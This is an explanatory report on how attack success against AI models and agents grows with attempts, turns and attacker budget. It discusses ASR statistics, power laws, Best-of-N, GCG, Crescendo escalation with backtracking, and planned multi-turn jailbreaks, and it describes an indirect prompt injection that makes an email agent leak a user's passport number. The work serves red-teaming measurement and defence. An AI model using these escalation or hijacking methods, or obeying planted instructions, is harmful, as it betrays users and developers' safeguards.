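# How attack success against AI agents grows with conversation length and attacker budget

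## What counts as an attack, a turn, an attempt and a budget

Developers and outside testers often examine an AI model by attacking it, a practice known as red teaming. People or programs try to make the model do something that its developer trained it to refuse, or that its user never requested, and then report how often they succeeded. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker reached the goal. ASR depends on both the model and the limits the tester sets on the attacker, such as the number of attempts or turns. A model that refuses a request once may comply on the tenth attempt, or after ten turns of conversation.

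### An agent and its two attackers

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act as well as write. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output, and puts the result into the next prompt. Processing an output can mean, for instance, calling a function that the model selected. These functions are the agent's tools, which may search a mailbox, run a command or book a flight. The developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools return generally reach the model as one combined input, with no firm boundary between instructions and data.

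The attacker may be the user. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The user writes to the model directly and uses each reply to choose the next message. NIST calls this capability query access.

The other attacker is a third party who may never open a session with the agent. In an indirect prompt injection, this person hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, calls this agent hijacking. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a user who has mentioned a passport number to an email agent and now asks for a summary of the latest email. The attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to send the private details to the attacker's address. The attack succeeds if the agent sends them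 and fails if it only summarises the email. The attacker needs control over only one document, and the person harmed is often the user.

Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained of constantly seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. The distinction matters when measuring success against budget because the two kinds of attacker use different resources. A jailbreaking user who meets a refusal can rephrase, argue, work up to the request over twenty messages or start a new session, and needs only one success. Retrying is easy unless the provider caps queries or bans the account. An attacker who sends a poisoned email often gets only one message in front of each victim and may never see what the agent did with it, but can compensate by targeting many people. In its 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model)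 for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If agents read all thousand emails and 1% obey, the attacker has ten victims without trying any of them twice.

The one-message limit applies only to delivery, however, and a third party can rehearse the injection beforehand. Google's test programs refine an injection over many rounds against the target system, then measure how well it works on conversations the attacker has never seen. Real attackers probably rehearse under worse conditions. Anthropic notes that they typically do not know the target deployment and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Tests often remove these obstacles. In the public competition on which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is based, participants saw the whole preceding conversation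 before they wrote their injection and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke.

### Turns, queries and attempts

A turn is one message from the attacker and the model's reply. A query is one call to the target model, whether in a new conversation or a continuing one. An attempt is one complete try at an attack from a fresh start, and it may take one turn or many.

For a simple chatbot, a ten-turn conversation is ten queries and one attempt. In other settings, the number of turns and the number of queries can differ. An agent may call its model several times within a single turn, once after each tool result. Dziemian and colleagues allowed exactly one turn per attack but any number of tool rounds within it. An attacker who replaces a refused message with a new one uses another query without lengthening the conversation.

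Researchers count attempts in different ways. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents an automated multi-turn attack, follows the common convention of counting a whole conversation as one attempt and judging success only by the model's last reply. It also defines a second measure that counts every turn as an attempt. A ten-turn conversation is one attempt under the first measure and ten under the second, so a reader who misses the definition can misjudge the attacker's effort by a factor of ten.

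The denominator has the same problem, so an ASR means little without its unit of trial. In the competition, participants could try an attack and see the response (a "chat") before deciding whether to request a verdict (a "submission"). The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 chats and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Dziemian and colleagues divide by chats, which is closer to the attacker's effort, although nobody judged the chats that participants did not submit.

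### Judges and rates

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded may be a person, a program or another model. Actions are easier to judge than prose. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had made the forbidden tool call, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10. The scoring criteria always included whether the reply hid the attack from the user.

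Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes enter the rate in a predictable way. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected measured rate for single tries is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

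In one example, two systems both break half the time, and a judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, one appears to break 46% of the time and the other 60%. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a false alarm will be counted as a success. If a model never breaks but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as successful attacks, and those errors are independent, the tester will have recorded a success on about 60% of the goals after 90 attempts at each.

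Repeated attempts also change what the success rate measures. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any of several attempts achieves it. The published figure is then a share of goals, and readers can infer little from it about the share of attempts that worked. Both Chouldechova and colleagues and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) stress this point. The clearest notation is ASR@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same goal succeeds, so ASR@1 is the single-attempt rate. But papers use such notation inconsistently. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), the 4 in "ASR@4" is the minimum harm score out of 5 that the reply must earn, not the number of attempts. *The Great Pretender* (2026) requires all k attempts to succeed, so its rate falls as k grows, while the usual ASR@k rises.

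### One log, four answers

An invented example shows how much these choices can change a result. A tester runs an email agent through 10 scenarios, each with its own user task and planted instruction, and makes 20 attempts at each. In seven scenarios, every attempt fails. In the other three, the attack succeeds seven times, twice and once, for a total of 10 successes in 200 attempts.

| Measure | How the log yields it | Result |
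|---|---|---|
| Attempt-level ASR | 10 of 200 attempts succeeded | 5% |
| ASR@5 | chance that 5 attempts drawn at random from a scenario's 20 include a success, averaged over the 10 scenarios | 16% |
| Scenario-level success | 3 of 10 scenarios broke at least once in 20 attempts | 30% |
| Success on every attempt | no scenario broke 20 times out of 20 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The attempt-level rate of 5% is the share of all attempts that succeed. Scenario-level success, the share of scenarios broken at least once, is six times higher and is the relevant measure if the attacker can keep trying. Anthropic publishes both figures from the same runs, and the gap can be even wider. In one coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, 9.26% of attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded, but 31 of the 40 scenarios were broken at least once.

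The attempt-level figure does not determine the scenario-level one. If each of the ten successes had come from a different scenario, the attempt-level ASR would still be 5%, but scenario-level success would be 100%. The scenario-level figure depends on how the successes cluster, which a test that tries each attack only once cannot measure. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes addressing this by running each attack many times and recording its success rate, to distinguish reliable attacks from lucky ones.

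Testing the same agent with only one attempt per scenario, drawn at random from the log, would produce no successful attacks 56% of the time. The agent would then pass the test even though three of the ten scenarios were breakable.

A scenario where each attempt has a 5% chance of success will survive 20 independent attempts about 36% of the time, so some of the seven scenarios where no attack succeeded may be breakable too. The 30% is the share of scenarios broken at least once in 20 attempts, and it could be higher with 200.

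### Four ways to spend more

The attacker budget is the total amount of resources the attacker may use, measured in turns, attempts, queries, tokens (the word fragments that models process), money or hours. It can grow in four ways.

An attacker can hold a longer conversation, and the best-known use of the extra turns is gradual escalation from harmless requests to the harmful one. An attacker can also restart more often and make more attempts, as the tester did in the invented log. A third option is to write a longer prompt. A many-shot attack, for example, fills the prompt with examples of a model complying and puts the real request at the end.

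The remaining way is to search better. A static attack is one that the attacker fixes in advance and replays unchanged, like the stored prompts in most benchmarks. An adaptive attack changes based on the target's responses. Two attackers with the same number of queries can differ greatly in how well they search, partly because they learn different amounts from each query. Some of Google's test attacks receive a probability of success for each candidate injection, while another sees only the text of the reply. Replaying old attacks can also make a new model look more secure than it is. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the success rate against one agent was 11% with the strongest existing attack and 81% with the strongest attack that red teamers wrote for that model.

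Using more of a budget on one of these leaves less for the others. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) calculates this tradeoff for an attacker with a fixed budget of B tokens. If each attempt uses a 100-token request plus L tokens of surrounding context, the attacker can make B/(100 + L) attempts. With 10,000 tokens, the best context length was 1,000 tokens, which allows about nine attempts. With 50,000 tokens, it was 10,000, which allows about five. Because the attacker with the larger budget did best with fewer, longer attempts, a tester who increased only the number of attempts would have underestimated that attacker.

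Comparisons between attacks go wrong for the same reason. *Fair ASR* (2026) observes that using the same datasets and judges does not give two attacks equal resources, and proposes allowing every attack the same number of calls to the target. This is a clear improvement, but *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that attacks with equal numbers of responses can still use unequal resources on helper models, gradient calculations and long replies. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, concludes from its budget comparison that for some methods ASR partly measures how much search the tester permitted.

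Any published ASR thus applies to one combination of conversation length, number of attempts, prompt length and quality of search. Many are measured at the low end of these four variables. A continuous integration (CI) check is an automated test that runs after every change to a system's code, prompt or model, so teams have good reason to keep it short. The shortest version sends one static message per scenario, once. NIST warns that current evaluations "may underestimate vulnerabilities accessible to actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". The size of the underestimate depends on how steeply success rises with each of the four variables, and on whether a result at one setting gives any reliable information about results at others.

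## How success grows when an attack is repeated

Making another attempt takes less skill than writing a better prompt, and its effect is easier to calculate. Suppose that every attempt at a goal succeeds with the same probability $p$ and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$. Independent probabilities multiply, so all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the chance of at least one success is

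$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 5%, ASR@10 is 40% and ASR@100 is 99.4%. The chance that every attempt fails decreases exponentially, halving every 13 or 14 attempts.

The formula describes repeated attempts at a single scenario. Published rates are usually averages over many scenarios, and an average rises more slowly.

### Why the average success probability misleads

If a test has one scenario that breaks on 10% of attempts and another that never breaks, the average success rate per attempt is again 5%. After 10 attempts, the first scenario has broken with probability 65%, so ASR@10 is 33%, compared with 40% if both scenarios broke on 5% of attempts. ASR@100 is 50% instead of 99.4%, and further attempts will not raise it.

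When $p$ varies between scenarios, the tester has to average the failure probabilities themselves:

$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over scenarios. For any $k$ above 1, the graph of $(1-p)^k$ against $p$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function evaluated at the average, so

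$$\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^k\right] \ge \left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^k.$$

Putting the average $p$ into the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on ASR@k. The true value reaches that limit only if all scenarios are equally hard. Otherwise ASR@k grows more slowly, because attacks succeed early on the easy scenarios and later attempts can add successes only on the harder ones that remain.

The beta distribution shows how large this effect can be. It is a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a mean of $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A small $\alpha$ places many scenarios close to $p=0$. If $p$ follows a beta distribution, the share of scenarios still unbroken after $k$ attempts is

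$$1-\text{ASR@}k = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+k)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+k)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large $k$. The unbroken share falls as a power of $k$, much more slowly than the exponential decline in each individual scenario's chance of staying unbroken. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=9.5$, the average $p$ is again 5%, but ASR@10 is 31%, ASR@100 is 71% and ASR@1,000 is 90%. Among the scenarios that remain unbroken after $k$ attempts, the average $p$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta+k)$. In this example, it drops from 5% to 0.45% after 100 attempts.

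### Best-of-N jailbreaking and its power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured such a curve over thousands of attempts. Their program randomly scrambles, recapitalises or replaces some of the characters in a harmful request and sends the result to the target model. A judge model grades the reply. If the attempt fails, the program makes a new random alteration to the original request, and it continues until it succeeds or has made $N$ attempts. It needs no access to the target model's internals and does not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

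The researchers used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and read every reply that the judge had flagged. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, they broke 89% of the requests on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Asking once, without altering the request, worked on 0.6% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on none for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first 100 attempts produced 53% to 71% of the eventual successes on the Claude and GPT models, compared with 22% to 30% on the Gemini models. A run of 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost $9 and broke 50% of the requests.

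Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are history. The shape of the curve has had a longer life. Plotted with logarithmic scales on both axes, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ against $N$ came out close to a straight line for most models, which corresponds to the power law

$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}.$$

When ASR is close to 1, $-\log(\text{ASR})$ is nearly equal to $1-\text{ASR}$, so the law describes how the unbroken share shrinks. If $b$ were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models on which the attack eventually worked best.

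A power law is a strange result for independent attempts, since the chance that all $k$ attempts fail, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by examining each request separately. Using the Best-of-N data, they confirmed that the curve for each request was exponential, and the power law appeared only in the average across requests.

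Their explanation rests on the hardest requests. After $k$ attempts, nearly every request with $p$ well above $1/k$ has broken, and nearly every request with $p$ well below $1/k$ has survived. The unbroken share at $k$ is thus roughly the share of requests with $p$ below $1/k$. Suppose that near zero the density of $p$ behaves like $C\,p^{\,b-1}$ for some constants $C$ and $b$. Averaging the survival probability, which is about $e^{-kp}$ for small $p$, then gives

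$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx \int_0^\infty C\,p^{\,b-1}e^{-kp}\,dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, conversely, under mild conditions a power law with exponent $b$ can arise only if the density near zero has this form. The beta distribution is the special case $b=\alpha$.

The theorems also explain why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with Best-of-N success rising faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the sampling budget, so the data contained no cluster of requests with $p$ near zero to slow the rise in average success.

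The exponent therefore depends on the test set as well as on the model. A tester who drops the hardest requests from a benchmark will measure a steeper curve for an unchanged model. Small tests also measure the hardest requests least accurately, because 100 attempts are too few to distinguish a $p$ of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

Testing an attack only a few times can badly underestimate how often it succeeds when repeated, as published results for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, show. The security firm Gray Swan attacked the model using its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which draws on attacks that people wrote in public competitions. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

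If $p$ were 4.7% for every scenario, ASR@10 would be $1-0.953^{10}$, or 38%, and ASR@100 would be 99%. The measured ASR@10 is only slightly lower than this, but the measured ASR@100 is 36 points lower.

A beta distribution still overestimates success at 100 attempts, although it should do better because it allows for hard scenarios. The first two measurements determine its two parameters: $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ must equal 0.047, and the exact formula at $k=10$ must give an unbroken share of 0.664. The solution, $\alpha\approx1.15$ and $\beta\approx23.4$, predicts 85% success at 100 attempts, which is 22 points above the measured value.

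The same calculation is possible for two rival models, whose figures Willison transcribed from Anthropic's chart.

| Model | Measured, 1 attempt | Measured, 10 attempts | Measured, 100 attempts | Equal $p$, prediction at 100 | Beta fit, prediction at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 99% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | over 99.9% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | over 99.9% | 93% |

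The beta fit is too high in all three cases, and by far the most for the most resistant model. Ten attempts provide little information about scenarios where attacks succeed less than once in a hundred attempts, but those scenarios largely determine ASR@100.

A much cruder assumption fits all three measurements for Opus 4.5. If 63% of the scenarios break with probability 7.5% per attempt and the other 37% never break, the predicted rates are 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%. Under this assumption, 1,000 attempts would still yield 63%, whereas the beta fit predicts 99%. Three data points are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. The two-group assumption does not hold generally, since it predicts 71% for Gemini 3 Pro at ten attempts and the measured rate is 60.7%.

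Other work has found the same kind of split. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits attack success against the attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, which rises quickly and then levels off. The two-group assumption produces the same kind of curve. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of Best-of-N attacks with up to 100 attempts, some harmful behaviours occurred on nearly every attempt, others occurred rarely, and a large share never occurred. A single beta distribution could not fit these results, so the researchers had to add a separate group with $p=0$ before fitting a beta distribution to the rest. However, a behaviour that never occurred in 100 attempts may still have a small nonzero $p$.

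The hundred attempts in Gray Swan's test were also different attacks, whereas under the simplest reading of $p$, the tester sends one prompt repeatedly. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, Gray Swan selected attacks that had already worked on several models. For each scenario, $p$ is therefore the average success rate of the selected attacks. The averaging formula still applies if the tester draws attacks at random. Drawing them without replacement makes $k$ failures in a row slightly less likely than $(1-p)^k$. That would raise ASR@100, so it cannot explain the shortfall.

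The size of the collection matters more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the ART benchmark as containing 4,700 attacks on 44 target behaviours, or about 107 per behaviour. If the collection used on Opus 4.5 was no larger, 100 attempts nearly exhausted it. Success would then have levelled off at 63% partly because few untried attacks remained, and someone who wrote new ones could break more scenarios. Anthropic itself expects determined attackers to do better if they have time to refine their methods.

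### When extrapolation works

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, had more success with the beta distribution. For each combination of three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges, they made 100 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. They used these to predict ASR@1,000 and compared the predictions with results from actual runs.

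An obvious method is to put each request's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$. This avoids the overestimate caused by averaging $p$ first, but underestimates success instead. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets $p=0$, so the method predicts that it will never succeed. For one combination, the method predicted 77% when the true rate was 93%. Its average error across all twelve combinations was 12 percentage points.

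Feng and colleagues instead estimated $\alpha$ from the success counts of all the requests together, in a way that allows for the uncertainty in each count. They took the measured ASR at $n=100$ as a starting point and used the power law only for the remaining growth:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\left(1-\text{ASR@}n\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The average error was 1.7 points. These forecasts had an advantage over the two-point fit for Opus 4.5 because the researchers knew how often the attack had succeeded on each request, started from a measured value at 100 attempts, and generated every new attempt by the same process as the old ones. Even so, they describe the fitted parameters as specific to one set of requests and one combination of attack, target and judge. Forecasts for a whole deployment raise further problems because the requests there differ from those in the benchmark.

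### Polynomial and exponential growth

A power law can continue only if some requests remain that are harder than any the attacker has broken. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) examines what happens when such requests run out. The paper calls its attacks prompt injections, but they are jailbreaks as this report uses the term, because the attacker adds a specially constructed string of tokens to their own harmful request. The attacker then samples many replies to the same prompt.

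The derivation makes two assumptions. For a given request, the samples are independent, each safe with probability $s=1-p$. Across requests, $s$ has a highest value, $e^{-\mu}$, and the share of requests within a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of that value is approximately $c\,\varepsilon^{\nu}$. The parameter $\mu$ thus measures how far the safest request falls short of perfect safety, and a larger $\nu$ means that fewer requests come close to being the safest. For large $k$, it follows that

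$$1-\text{ASR@}k \approx c\,\Gamma(\nu+1)\,k^{-\nu}e^{-\mu k}.$$

If $\mu=0$, some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. The exponential factor disappears, leaving the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived, with exponent $\nu$. If $\mu$ is above zero, even the safest request has a fixed chance of succeeding on each attempt, and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

The change becomes visible only when $k$ approaches $1/\mu$. Suppose the safest request breaks once in 1,000 attempts. At 100 attempts, the exponential factor reduces the unbroken share by only about 10%, which a tester could easily miss. At 1,000 attempts, it reduces the share to a little over a third of what the power law alone would give, and at 10,000 attempts to about one part in 22,000. A tester who stopped at 100 attempts would therefore see a power law and have no sign that success would soon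 grow much faster.

Halder and colleagues attribute the switch from polynomial to exponential growth to the strength of the attack relative to the model's safety training. Growth stays polynomial under a weak attack because some requests remain almost perfectly safe, whereas a strong attack raises $p$ for every request, including the safest, and growth becomes exponential. Under attack, GPT-Turbo-4.5 still followed an approximate power law, while the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct deviated sharply from one. The wider experiments in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* cover models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two methods of generating the added string (GCG and AutoDAN) and two sets of harmful requests (AdvBench and HarmBench).

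The researchers also built a simplified theoretical model that produces both patterns. It borrows from the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials with disordered interactions. In the model, a reply is a string of two symbols, and each prompt sets random interactions that give every string an energy. Low-energy strings are the most likely replies, and they gather in clusters, a few of which count as unsafe. The attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls replies towards the unsafe clusters. A weak field, representing a short added string, produces the power law, while a strong field, representing a long one, produces exponential growth.

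This shows that a single mechanism can produce both curves, but a two-symbol language without grammar is very different from a real model's output. The experiments mainly test the shape of the curves, and Halder and colleagues call the agreement qualitative. The formula for large $k$ does not depend on the spin-glass picture and holds for any system that meets the two assumptions.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both the fixed power law and the interpretation of the exponential phase. A benchmark has a finite number of requests, so after enough attempts only the hardest is likely to remain unbroken. The chance that any single request remains unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, so every benchmark curve eventually becomes exponential if its hardest request can be broken at all. This change happens after roughly $1/p_{\min}$ attempts, where $p_{\min}$ is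 the probability of breaking the hardest request per attempt. Adding harder requests would delay it.

To test this, Biroli ran up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests on small open-weight models. Most of the experiments added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals. The exponent never settled on a fixed value. It rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after a few hundred, then rose sharply as the hardest request came to dominate the curve. When Biroli recalculated the curve using random subsets of the requests, the curves for smaller subsets became exponential sooner, as the finite-list explanation predicts.

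Biroli's model replaces the beta distribution with an approximately log-normal one, in which the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve across requests. A log-normal distribution has fewer extremely hard requests than any power law would need, so the exponent keeps increasing slowly. When fitted to the first 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, the log-normal distribution predicted the share of requests still unbroken more accurately than the beta distribution did for both models tested.

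The choice of judge had a large effect on when the exponential phase began. One judge flagged 4.4% of the replies as harmful, and a stricter one flagged 0.3%. When people checked the flags on one model blind, only 14% of the first judge's were correct, against 79% of the stricter judge's. With the stricter judge, the exponential phase did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and the fitted model placed it at around 20,000. False alarms can make the hardest requests seem breakable, so the exponential phase appears to start earlier. The drift in the exponent appeared with both judges.

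Biroli and Halder's group agree on the mathematics, since in both accounts exponential growth begins once the smallest $p$ is well above $1/k$. They disagree on whether the smallest $p$ is a feature of the attack and the model or depends on which requests happen to be on the list. Biroli's subset experiment is good evidence for the second view, but only for random alterations and models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Nobody has yet repeated it with optimised strings such as those GCG produces, which could raise the smallest $p$ on any list. Repeating Halder and colleagues' experiments with progressively longer lists would help to settle the disagreement. If the turning point stayed in place as requests were added, that would favour their explanation.

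### More samples or better prompts

An attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly or vary it each time, and varying it usually works better. In the original Best-of-N experiments, 500 altered versions of a text request had 3.5 to 22 times the success rate of 500 identical copies, depending on the model. Even good alterations still depended on chance. When Hughes and colleagues sent prompts that had already worked again, the model produced a harmful reply only about 20% of the time.

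Biroli's analysis treats the two choices as separate budgets, $N$ altered prompts with $M$ replies to each. For a single request, the chance that everything fails is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^M\right]\right)^N,$$

where the average now runs over possible alterations. Jensen's inequality applies here too. For a fixed total of $N\times M$ replies, taking one reply from each new alteration is at least as good as taking several from fewer alterations, because the attacker avoids spending many queries on a bad one. Biroli finds that the difference is small while $M$ is low. Extra replies to the same prompt can then be the better purchase if altering the prompt costs more than sampling.

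The amount of computation an attack needs matters far more when the attacker deliberately improves the prompt. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between optimising a prompt and sampling replies to it. They ran five established attacks on four open-weight models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and sampled many replies at each stage of the optimisation.

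Attacks that optimise a prompt typically run many optimisation steps and then sample only one reply, even though a single step took 35 to 392 times as much computation as a 256-token reply. In standard GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, that reply accounts for less than 0.01% of the computation. Using some of the computation to sample more replies raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation, or achieved the same rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

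This follows from the basic formula. When each attempt has a small chance $p$ of success, the chance that all $k$ attempts fail is about $e^{-kp}$, which depends only on the product of $k$ and $p$. If an attacker has a budget of 1,000 replies, one GCG step uses up the equivalent of 92 and leaves 908, so the step is worthwhile only if it raises $p$ by at least a tenth of its value. Many steps do not raise it that much. Beyer and colleagues found that only GCG and, to a lesser degree, an attack called PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. The optimisation mostly made refusals less common, without making the compliant replies more harmful.

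Repeated sampling alone does little for an attacker when $p$ is close to zero. On a version of Llama 2 7B with extra safety training, sampling 50 replies after five GCG steps produced an ASR of 4%. After 250 steps, a single reply also produced 4%, but 50 replies produced 52%, because the optimisation had raised $p$ enough for repeated sampling to work. A test that increased only the number of steps or only the number of replies would have measured an ASR of 4% instead of 52%.

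Other combinations save attempts in the same way. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed about 6,000 Best-of-N attempts to reach 74% success, but only 274 when they added a many-shot attack to each prompt. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replaces gradient-based optimisation with best-of-N selection and reports reaching competitive success rates 10 to 100 times faster than earlier attacks that optimise a suffix. Anthropic has used the name "Best-of-N" more loosely, for an adaptive internal attacker that gets 100 attempts in each test environment. The formulas for independent attempts do not apply to this attacker.

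Success rates rise at different speeds as attempts are added, so the number of attempts can change which attack or model comes out ahead. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, random text alterations were less effective against GPT-4.1-mini at one attempt than ADV-LLM, an attack that uses a specially trained model to write suffixes. By 15 attempts the alterations were more effective, and at 1,000 their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM, according to the HarmBench judge. With one reply to a fully optimised GCG prompt, Gemma 3 1B looked safer than Llama 3.1 8B, with an ASR of 20% against 37%. With 50 replies, Gemma's ASR was 87% and Llama's was 79%.

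## How gradual escalation works, and at which turn it succeeds

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that no attempt affects the next. That assumption fails for turns within a conversation, because the target model receives the whole earlier exchange with each new message. Gradual escalation relies on this, since an attacker can use nine turns to prepare the tenth.

### The escalation loop

Most automated versions of this attack repeat the same cycle. An attacker model writes the next message based on the goal and the conversation so far. The target replies, and a judge, usually a third model, scores the reply for refusal and for progress towards the goal. After a useful reply, the attacker moves to a more demanding request. After a refusal, it can rephrase the request and leave the refusal in the conversation, or it can backtrack by deleting the refused message and trying another from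 the same point. If the conversation stalls or reaches its turn limit, the attacker restarts with an empty history.

Backtracking works because the target model's only record of a conversation is the text it receives with each message. Once the attacker deletes a refusal, the target has no record of it, while the attacker model keeps a log of what failed. The deleted exchange still uses a query, although researchers often leave it out of the turn count.

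### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, the best-known attack of this kind. The attacker starts with a general question about a subject connected to the goal. Each later message asks the model to expand on, combine or restyle something in its previous reply. Because the attacker can refer to it indirectly, the sensitive wording comes from the model, and a filter that checks only the user's messages has little to detect.

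The researchers used GPT-4 to automate the attack. Before each turn, it received a description of the technique, the goal, its earlier questions, summaries of the replies and the judge's scores. A second judge checked the first one's reasoning, because the first sometimes found that a reply met the goal but declined, on safety grounds, to label it a success. Another judge checked for refusals, and each refusal triggered a backtrack, up to a limit of ten. Each conversation could last up to ten rounds, and the researchers ran ten separate conversations for each goal.

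On 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 and 82.6% of those with Gemini Pro. With ten conversations per request, it succeeded at least once for 98% of the requests on GPT-4 and all of them on Gemini Pro. These higher rates reflect repeated attempts as well as long conversations.

Without backtracking, the attack succeeded less often on some tasks and just as often on others. GPT-4 still wrote one kind of political misinformation in every run, but an extremist manifesto became difficult to obtain. Doubling the limit to 20 rounds recovered only part of the loss.

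The paper also lists the fewest turns any successful run needed for each of 15 tasks on five models. The fastest success took four turns or fewer in 66 of the 75 task-model combinations, including 13 where it took one turn. It took five to ten turns in six combinations, and no run succeeded in the other three. These figures are for the fastest of ten runs, so a typical success took longer.

### Planned ladders, actors and teams

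Crescendo writes each request after reading the last reply, whereas *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has a helper model write 12 increasingly harmful requests in advance. After a refusal, the program deletes the refused request and checks whether the target model's previous answer fully matched the request before it. If that answer was too cautious, the program asks the target model to revise it. Otherwise, the program inserts a new request, halfway in harmfulness between the last accepted request and the refused one. With three attempts per goal and an average of 16 queries, the method succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests, averaged over seven models.

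*LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024) presents ActorBreaker, which other papers often call ActorAttack. *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the attack's two stages. The attacker first uses the model's own knowledge to list people and things connected to the harmful subject, such as media or cultural references, and then writes a chain of questions that leads from one of these "actors" towards the goal. Each actor offers a different starting point, so the attacker can pursue a single goal through many different conversations.

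*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the loop between four models. A planner writes many plans, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and a sequence of turns. An attacker follows one plan, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. The conversation advances unless the score falls, in which case an optimiser rewrites the message and tries again. If a plan ends without success and turns remain, the planner extends it.

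Successful X-Teaming attacks took about four turns, but much of the method's strength came from trying more plans. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with multi-turn safety training, success rose from 70.7% with 10 plans to 97.6% with 40. Each plan starts a new conversation, so the increase came from extra attempts rather than longer conversations. The verifier's scores are used both to steer the attack and to determine when it has succeeded. Its verdicts matched those of the HarmBench classifier 84.5% of the time, and an attack that stops at the first top score will sometimes stop when it hasn't succeeded.

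### People running the loop by hand

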